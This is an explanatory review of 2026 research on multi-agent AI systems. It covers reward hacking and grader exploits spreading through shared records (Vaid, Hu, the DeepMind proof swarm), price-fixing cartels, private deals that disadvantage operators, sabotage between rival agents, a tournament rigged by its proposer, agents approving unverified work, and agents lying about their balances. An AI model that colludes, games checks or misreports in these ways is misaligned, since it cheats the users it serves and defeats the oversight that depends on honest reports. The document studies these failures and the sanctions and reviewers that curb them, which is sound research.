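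Kumar and colleagues had told the agents to keep their deadlines private, but the agents disclosed them anyway and built rules on them. The agents could not check one another's claims. Bidding high uses up credits, but claiming a tight deadline does not, so an agent could have jumped the queue by lying. An Opus 5 agent spotted a similar problem when a rival proposed that a tie go to whoever had asked for the earlier place. The agent replied that everyone would then ask for first place, since they would lose nothing by asking.

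### Deals that no operator approved

In round 3 of one GLM-5.3 run, an agent gave up first place to another in return for a promise of support the next time they tied. They tied again in round 4. The agent that owed the favour argued in its messages that it should go first, but recorded in its private reasoning that it kept the deal. One agent wrote of such a promise that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment".

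This may be admirable, but each agent is supposed to be working for somebody, and its place in the queue matters to that person. In a real deployment, the operator might not know about a deal, because agents made many of their arrangements in private messages. These deals could considerably harm an agent's work. One GLM-5.2 agent complained that "rotation deals and late positions" had ruined the previous task for itself and another agent. It had spent over 1,000 of at most 1,500 seconds waiting and had finished with 0% test coverage.

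Agents also decided for themselves when to stop competing. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents that were short of time bid 101 credits on average, while those with time to spare bid 46. In the third task, the agents short of time bid 70 and the others bid 225. Kumar and colleagues think the agents had become better at judging when too little time remained to finish. Dropping out leaves the machine to others who can use it, but an operator might have preferred the agent to keep trying.

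Kumar and colleagues compare the standing deals to bid rotation, in which supposed competitors take turns to win so that none of them has to bid high. Some coalitions also favoured a member over an outsider with much the same claim. The judges found this in 6% of GLM-5.2's rounds, 3% of Kimi K3's and 2% of Opus 5's. In under 1% of GLM-5.2's rounds, an agent gave different rivals inconsistent information to keep them from combining. These rates are low, but nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. Kumar and colleagues worry that in mixed groups, agents running the best models could form coalitions that cheaper agents can't join, which would disadvantage the people using the cheaper ones. They leave mixed groups for future work.

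### Why the deals broke down

As runs went on, agents relied less on favours and coalitions and more on money. In runs with fixed bids, the median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter to 625 in the last for GLM-5.3, and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. Kumar and colleagues call this a bidding war. In another comparison, however, GLM-5.3's average bid fell between the first task and the last when all the agents had equal budgets, and rose when one had a larger budget than the others.

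The reports between tasks may have helped to break up the deals. Kumar and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the reports to list every strategy that hadn't led to a finished program and warn the agent not to use it again. But no agent on any model finished a program in the first task, so by this standard every strategy had failed. An agent that had made a sensible deal got the same advice as one that had made a foolish deal, and agents can't correct their rules if the feedback doesn't distinguish good ones from bad.

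It is also hard to tell whether the rules helped. Kumar and colleagues haven't tested whether groups with more rules missed fewer deadlines or made more progress, or compared the negotiations with a central scheduler.

When the researchers gave one agent 500 extra credits, it won first place in 73% of the rounds it entered if the agents ran Luna, but in only 34% if they ran GLM-5.3. The richer GLM-5.3 agent may simply have spent its money too early, since it won 45% of rounds while it had most of its budget left and 11% once it had spent most of it. The lower win rate therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.3's rules held the richer agent in check.

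The experiment also did not test whether agents punish those who break a deal. The scheduling program acted on the ballots automatically, so the order of the queue needed no other enforcement. An agent's only incentive to keep a promise about a later round was concern for its reputation and future dealings.

Reputation may not be enough elsewhere. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents with a shared goal broke their commitments to one another even when they communicated well. Each agent added a feature to the same software on a separate virtual machine. Keeping a promise could take many steps of work that a partner couldn't easily check, whereas an agent in *SCARCE* could keep its word with a single ballot.

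Agents can punish one another in other settings, with mixed results. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a study by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents came to punish those who failed to punish defectors. But when the researchers prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheats were punished.

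### Whether agents invent these rules or recall them

Shortest job first, closest deadline first and first come, first served are all standard scheduling methods. The models' training data certainly covered them, along with a great deal about precedent. Kimi K2.6 showed almost no institutional behaviour, yet it used shortest job first in 41% of rounds, so an agent doesn't need a shared history to adopt that rule. The instruction to treat slot length as a secondary consideration also pointed towards it.

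Researchers had already argued over this problem in a simpler experiment. Pairs of agents each picked one of several letters or words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. After many rounds with changing partners, the population settled on the same choice. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They showed the set-up to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating the choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

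In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their experiment by pointing out that knowing a group will converge isn't enough to predict which letter it will converge on. The winner varied between runs and between models. A small group of agents that always made a different choice could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the models were following a script. When asked, every model assumed it was playing a single opponent, although an agent that stuck to its first successful choice would have stopped the population from agreeing.

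This defence works well when the options are equivalent, as two letters are. It works less well for *SCARCE*, because there are textbook reasons to run shorter jobs first, and few people would think of counting down from the highest task number. The agent that adopted the tie-break by task number did so because every other agent could arrive at it alone.

Agents do much worse when they can't recall the rule. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated community with an arbitrary rule, such as queueing in a zigzag or using only certain doors. Nobody told the newcomer the rule, but a red cross appeared over anyone who broke it. After 200 steps, the best model could complete its task without breaking the rule in only 55.3% of tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but learned little from seeing others sanctioned.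 The models tested included Opus 5, which made the most rules in *SCARCE*.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), agents would discuss a problem with a newcomer only if it followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even in a version that used a frontier model. They did better with an added component that looked for the rule, but they also copied their neighbours' irrelevant habits and kept doing so when this put them at a disadvantage. The newcomer in the main experiments was a small model, so larger ones might be more selective.

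The agents in *SCARCE* may have done better partly because they stated their rules in words and gave reasons for them. Agents generally follow a written rule more easily than they infer one from other agents' behaviour, which is also why instruction files are useful. If this explanation is right, agents' institutions would depend heavily on somebody writing the rules down.

Agents can accumulate institutions even if they recall some rules from training data, just as Henry II's advisers built novel disseisin from existing legal elements. The test is whether a group's own decisions change what it does later. The Kimi K3 agents cited who had won the tie in round 19, which they couldn't have learned from training data. But they might have reached the same result without that record and cited it only to support a rule they already preferred.

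Researchers could test this by altering the record so that the agents in round 31 read that the longer slot won in round 19. The precedent would be guiding them if they followed the altered record, but if they still put the shorter slot first, they would be relying on a familiar scheduling rule instead. A harder test would give a group an arbitrary tie-break, such as odd task numbers before even ones, and then replace the agents one at a time. If the newcomers kept to the rule and applied it sensibly to cases that its first users never met, recall of familiar rules could hardly explain it.

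## Whether agents settle conflicts and stop cheating by themselves

In *SCARCE*, a scheduling program carried out whatever order the agents voted for, so no agent had to make another obey. Other experiments from 2026 gave agents rivals with opposing instructions, or colleagues who cheated, and left the agents to deal with the problem themselves.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language. Only one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

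With all the models, the agents soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another's work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in.

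The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, one agent first won by force and then gave up its advantage. Three copies of one model may also understand one another more easily than agents from different companies would. Each run was separate, so no later dispute tested whether a truce would hold or whether anyone would treat it as a precedent.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents invented a tournament to settle the dispute. They tested which language gave the fastest program, and the losers handed the codebase to the winner. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers kept their word even though it meant abandoning their users' instructions. So the agents could bind themselves to a result, but the agent that proposed the rule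 had shaped it in its own favour, and the users had no say.

According to METR, agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI also invented signals to hold or veto shared actions, but the signals sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict.

Agents can also fail to settle a conflict that has a solution. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents separate requests that affected the same code. For example, one user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another an option to reverse the order. Each agent could rewrite the same line so that its own feature worked but the other's broke, even though a single line could support both.

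On 85 of these conflicting tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests satisfied them 62% of the time. Two agents working at the same time, each unaware of the other, satisfied both requests 16% of the time. Telling them about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right things, but some read their messages too late, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. When they took turns editing the code, they succeeded about half the time. The researchers imposed this rule, and Mediratta and colleagues doubt that it would work for a hundred agents, each waiting for the other ninety-nine.

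### Job titles and separate files

Anthropic also tested whether a hierarchy would help larger groups. Its game-building swarms, mentioned earlier, had 10 to 80 agents, and each swarm received one of three prompts. The first told the agents only to form teams. The second specified the teams, such as programmers, artists and play testers. The third appointed a chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it.

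The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and unplayable speeds. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompts. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a smaller share of their work as the swarms grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and so had little to dispute. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files widely and merged most of its changes.

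This is weak evidence against designed institutions, because the hierarchy consisted of instructions in a prompt. Anthropic doesn't mention the chief executive having any power over agents that ignored it. Cursor's engineers, by contrast, got better results from fixed roles after their agents had failed to manage a shared file.

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. Newer models reached truces more often, which seems to count against this. But Anthropic notes that its most capable models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and that greater ability let them use force sooner. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training to protect agents from one another can backfire. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed cartels and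 threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training.

### Price-fixing and other private deals

Agents can sustain cooperation when it benefits them at somebody else's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same goods, which cost each agent the same amount. Customers were expected to buy from the cheapest seller, so each agent had a reason to undercut the others. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

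In the standard theory, the threat of a price war keeps sellers from breaking such a deal. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at the high price. One can earn 16 for a single round by undercutting the other, but after that both charge the competitive price and earn 4 a round. If each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, a seller can expect a total of 50 from keeping the deal and 32 from breaking it. If the chance is only 20%, the totals are 12.5 and 17. The deal therefore fails if either seller cares little about the future or can't see that the other has undercut it.

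In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They set each agent's patience through its instructions.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
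| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Models of different sizes still colluded, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The patient agents often wrote about avoiding price wars, but Keppo and colleagues don't claim to know why the agents kept prices high. Collusion failed with five sellers, but that may also depend on the set-up, since Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight.

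How a company deploys its pricing agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period after reading the full market history, including their rivals' prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level when all the competing agents instead read summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing less often. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so access to the history may not fully explain the result. But a detailed record of how others have behaved, which made honest trade profitable in the law merchant model, can also help a cartel keep prices high.

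Agents may also come to tolerate each other's breaches of a rule. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two agents repeatedly checked each other's work under a rule that they could approve it only after reading the other's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and each message could hold only 200, so an agent that obeyed the rule had to reject everything. But agents earned points for judging correctly whether the work was sound, which usually meant approving it. At first they rejected the work, but in time both approved it based on a summary.

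Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, once both agents in a pair had approved each other's work in two episodes. He then restarted the pairs under different conditions. When he told the agents that the rewards had ended, they went on approving each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. Pairs that had never received rewards never approved each other's work. Wiping both agents' memories ended the practice in every pair.

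When the rewards had stopped and Cahyono replaced only one agent, the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. For two of the models, this was less often than with its old partner, so working with an agent that followed the rule had some effect. But while the rewards continued, the newcomer often started approving unverified work too. Among Gemini agents, for example, the practice returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new.

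The agents' past approvals had in effect become precedents against the written rule. This isn't clearly a fault, because nobody could approve anything under the rule, and accepting summaries was a reasonable way to get work done. The agents could still check work. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, they read the logs and wrongly approved only 2 of 135 submissions. Penalties worked less well. An audit message that identified the breach and deducted points cut the practice of accepting summaries to 19% of episodes for one model, but only to 82% and 86% for the others.

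### Copies that make the same mistake

Agents can enforce rules on one another only if some behave well when others don't, and copies of one model often act alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. Anthropic also had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment. In another experiment, agents competing for places in a job queue flooded it with requests, and no well-behaved majority was left to object. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

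Similarity also reduces the value of having several judges, because averaging their opinions doesn't remove the errors they share. If each of *N* judges has an error with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N*.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this effect by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The variance of the remainder was about 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below about 0.010. On these figures, averaging ten models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

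The correlation was stronger between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Anderson sensibly recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family, but this may help less than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that interaction between agents itself produced correlated errors and converging preferences, and that the remedies tested did not work.

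Agreement among agents isn't always harmful, and the danger is greatest when they all rely on the same faulty record. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When every agent read the same false commentary, however, the average error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. These results come from trading, which differs from judging disputes.

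### The complaints that nobody read

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes this happening in a Google DeepMind project meant to study collaboration. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, written so that a computer could check the proofs. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Any proof that passed the automatic grader went into the library for the others to study. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

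In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it change what the symbols in a conjecture meant, so that an unproved statement became trivially true. The grader accepted the false proofs and the library published them. Other agents looking for good techniques found the trick there and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

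Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that, by the paper's count, 9% of the agents used the trick without hesitation and another 5% used it after first holding back. Some of the 5% saw false proofs pass and decided that the warning about detection was a bluff. Others had lost problems to cheats while working on real proofs, because only the first accepted answer to each problem counted. Sixty-two per cent of the agents never noticed the cheating.

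The remaining 24% objected, though nobody had asked them to enforce any rules. One agent audited the library, warned three others privately, demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and stopped work in protest. Another confirmed that the trick worked, refused to use it, and posted a public warning. Several proposed fixes to the grader. They sent their complaints to a feedback channel they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read it during the run.

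Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the objectors "lacked operational enforcement tools". The objectors couldn't formally dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the only public classification of right and wrong was the grader's, and it was mistaken. Paglieri and colleagues don't think fixing the grader would be enough, because agents that try to cheat will keep looking for flaws. They also warn against cutting off communication, since the objectors discovered the fraud through the same library that spread it.

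The study suggests that some agents will try to enforce a rule without being told to, but it can't show that they would have succeeded with better tools. The power to delete false proofs would also let agents delete honest ones, and cheats could have accused the objectors. A human reading the complaints might have needed more than 27 minutes to work out who was right. The project also made cheating unusually attractive, because every false proof permanently took a problem away from the honest agents. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, but the agents in the run described all used the same model.

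### Cheating as precedent

In that library, acceptance by the grader worked as a bad precedent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how much of the spread of cheating comes from seeing a cheat and how much from seeing that somebody approved it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report a problem they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

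When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One agent followed precedent over a written rule, explaining that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

Agents were less likely to copy a cheat once its approval had been withdrawn, but many still did. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that had been accepted, and 68% still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. Unlike a rejected argument in a law report, which is of little use to the next litigant, rejected code still shows the next agent how to pass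 the test.

To test how far one example of cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. None of the code was labelled. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some neighbours may have cheated independently for the same reasons, so the gap probably overstates the effect of exposure. But in experiments where Vaid controlled the record, adding one accepted cheat to it raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for one model and from 17% to 58% for another.

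Bad precedents can therefore spread through a shared record at least as easily as good ones. In Vaid's experiments they had an advantage, because honest code always failed the faulty test and so never earned the label "accepted". Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, explain why this matters. They model a chain of agents in which each sees *k* accepted submissions from the one before. If *θ* is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of the *k* is a cheat, and *u* is its chance of solving the task honestly when it has seen no cheats, then a small share of cheats is multiplied at each step by about

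*R* = *kθ* ÷ *u*.

Suppose an agent sees five submissions and has an 8% chance of copying a single cheat among them. If it can solve half the tasks honestly, *R* is 0.8 and cheating dies out. If it can solve only a fifth of them, *R* is 2 and cheating spreads. Honest solutions displace cheats only if agents can produce enough honest ones, so a shared record is most at risk on hard problems.

Hu and colleagues also found that, as a cheat passed down some chains, agents added comments presenting it as legitimate. These comments became more common and more persuasive after the agent that first cheated had left. Unlike judges who distinguish a precedent, these agents added reasons without changing the result, which made a bad precedent harder to recognise.

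Neither study shows that all models behave this way. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did, at least on its first attempt. Most of Vaid's agents, including all those in the networks, used the same model.

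The habit of cheating also faded when the record changed. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks followed the rule. Agents that met a new problem within the same conversation followed it less reliably, and 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. Forgetting therefore limits the damage from harmful precedents, though it also makes it hard for useful ones to build up.

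### Warnings, reviewers and fines

Honest agents in Vaid's networks could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings that named the faulty test. With warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In a smaller team whose unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

An informal objection could stop a practice from becoming established, but it was weak against an official decision. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that honest agents have time to object. The experiments don't show how often agents would object in practice, because the researchers arranged the warnings. They also planted 64 honest agents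 in each network, a quarter of the total, which may be more than an ordinary project would have.

A warning works only if other agents believe it. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in groups either kept their evidence to themselves or gave way once a consensus had formed, so a jury of agents might easily ignore the one agent that had seen the cheating.

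Reviewers with the power to refuse work do better than warnings. Hu and colleagues had separate agents accept or reject each submission. These reviewers blocked most cheats but also turned away some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed tests, a result that had also misled other programmers.

Seeing others punished can strongly affect agents that haven't yet done anything wrong. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation. The cheapest compliant supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest non-compliant one charged $2,800. When the regulation was loosely worded and weakly enforced, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a compliant supplier 8% of the time. Once it read that another company had been fined, it did so 92% of the time. News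 that a company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the drop was significant in only two models.

The agents in *NormGym* learned little from seeing others punished, probably because nobody had told them the rule. Okamoto and colleagues gave their agents both the rule and the penalty in writing, but the agents only read about fines. Nobody asked them to fine another agent or to give anything up to do so.

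An agent can obey a rule less often when the penalty is weak than when no penalty is mentioned. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the regulation when it was a plain command that mentioned no fine. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. If the chance of an audit were 10%, breaking the rule would cost $240 on average and save $2,400. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, it obeyed every time. Small first fines worked well in the villages that Ostrom studied, but offenders there had to go on living among the people who had caught them, and they faced larger fines if they offended again. An agent that makes one purchase and then forgets it has only that fine to consider.

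## Designed and self-amended rules in simulated agent societies

Okamoto and colleagues changed the rule and the penalty for one agent at a time. Other researchers have simulated whole markets and towns, where they can keep the agents the same and change only the rules. Some of these simulations fix the rules before the agents start. In others, the agents can amend the rules by vote, and in one, new rules appear only after a dispute that existing law doesn't cover. None of these studies compares all three arrangements in the same world, so differences between their results may also come from the models, the tasks or the scoring.

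### A ban in the prompt and a ban with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fixed rules could stop two firms from colluding. A separate agent ran each firm and decided every round how much to make of two products. The more the firms made of a product, the lower its price. Competing firms make some of both products, but they can earn more if each takes one and leaves the other to its rival. Earlier work had found that agents often do this without communicating.

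In one setting, the firms had no rules. In another, their prompts contained a ban on dividing the market. In the third, a program tracked each firm's output and market share. If the market looked divided, the program issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. The firms could see their status and earn back good standing.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Public rules with sanctions |
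|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

Each column covers 90 runs with six combinations of models. The ban in the prompt made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules. That is also about 1.28 times the typical spread between runs (Cohen's *d*), and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

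The firms didn't simply obey the public rules. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect collusion to stop when

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the chance that colluding leads to a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding for a round. If dividing the market brings in an extra 1,000 and the program catches it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least 2,000. For a ban with no penalty, *S* is zero, so it can restrain only agents that are already inclined to obey.

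The experiment probably overstates the effect of sanctions. The program decided which firms to punish partly by the same measures of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could improve its score by staying just below the program's thresholds. The researchers had also chosen the fines by trying several versions in pilot runs. Firms subject to sanctions received a notice every round explaining how to recover their standing, while firms with only the written ban did not. A test with notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

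Written commands can work, as one did for Gemini 3 Flash in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, but they may be better at forbidding purchases from a banned supplier than at forbidding firms to divide a market. Buying from a banned supplier is a single, recognisable act, while two firms can drift into dividing a market over many rounds without either deciding to break a rule.

### Rules that suit one model and not another

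Rules also affect agents that aren't trying to break any. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had four buyers and four sellers trade under five rules. The buyers' maximum prices and the sellers' costs were the same in every market. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from trade that the agents achieved.

| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
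|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, matched centrally | 92 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 89 |
| Open bidding, one agent at a time | 80 | 89 | 81 | 35 | 72 |
| Sellers post prices | 68 | 75 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Buyers post prices | 68 | 86 | 51 | 60 | 66 |
| Random pairs bargain | 54 | 57 | 33 | 81 | 56 |
| Average | 73 | 81 | 57 | 69 | |

The best rule beat the worst by 32 points on average, and the best model beat the worst by 24, so changing the rules mattered at least as much as changing the model.

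Part of this happens because the rule pairs agents at random. A buyer who would pay at most 50 may meet a seller whose cost is 65, and they have nothing to gain from trading. Even perfect bargainers would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain under this rule. Gemini's agents came close to that limit, while Claude's fell far short. But Gemini's agents did much worse than the others with open bidding, so a designer who had tested open bidding only on the other three models would not have seen the problem.

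The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14% when they posted prices themselves. Whoever made the offer tended to make it too generous, so the power to set prices favoured the other side, contrary to what a designer might have expected.

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, found a similar dependence on the model when they modelled teams of agents on seven historical governments. In their version of Tang China, one agent plans, another reviews the plan and can send it back, and six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. On 23 office tasks, this was the best arrangement for MiniMax M2.5, which scored 88%, and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 27%. With Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved a plan.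 Kimi did best with the Mongol Empire's chain of command, and Gemini with the self-governing domains of Edo Japan.

The gap between the best and worst government was 45 points for MiniMax and about 60 for each of the other models. On a harder set of 104 tasks, it shrank to between 8 and 12 points. Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exact rankings may not hold, but a team that spends all its steps rejecting plans has a structural problem. The agents in these teams also shared a goal, so the study shows how to divide work but provides little evidence about how to settle disputes between agents with different goals.

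Small rules can also have large effects. In the code market of *House Rules*, agents made about 12 purchases in three hours when they could read public reviews, between two and three when they couldn't, and 32 when the rules made code free to the buyer.

### A constitution that agents can amend

A designer who can't predict how a model will respond to a rule might let the agents change the rule. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents began with a constitution that banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and they could amend it at the town hall with 70% of the vote. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

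| Town | Alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Rose throughout |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Rose quickly until everyone had died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Few |

Agents in every society had the same power to amend the rules, but those with the greatest need for new rules used it least. All the Grok agents died within four days, and the GPT-5-mini agents died without casting a vote. The Claude agents had no crime but wrote the most new articles, on matters such as taxing inaction and making claims falsifiable. They cast 98% of their votes in favour. The Gemini agents added 12 articles while their crimes kept rising. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed the articles they passed.

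Agents broke the constitution even in the peaceful town. The researchers compared agents' pleas for help with their account balances and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent said it had no credits left while it still had some, more than in any other town.

Votes also didn't always take effect. In the mixed town, agents approved the creation of a new member and the town hall recorded this as done, but the new member never appeared. The survivors spent days on a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer.

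Agents could vote to sanction one another, and the town had a police station. But *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) states that reporting a crime there had no effect and that nobody punished any crime. The original designers wanted to see whether agents would follow shared rules without enforcement.

### Punishing crimes and blocking them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version of the town and added enforcement. They used only a newer Grok model, because the Grok town had been one of the most violent. They ran each setting three to five times for two or three simulated days.

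In their first study, each agent signed its actions in a permanent record. The record alone made no meaningful difference because nothing used it. Next, the software blocked the four criminal actions (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson). Crime necessarily fell to zero, but one of the three towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. The original Grok agents seem to have died for the same reason, so a police force might not have saved them.

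The second study compared blocking with punishment. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and the software punished the offender if it accepted the report. In one setting, it accepted reports about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over such crimes. In another, it checked the signed record and accepted every true report. The table gives totals over five runs.

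| Enforcement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, proof from the record | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 |

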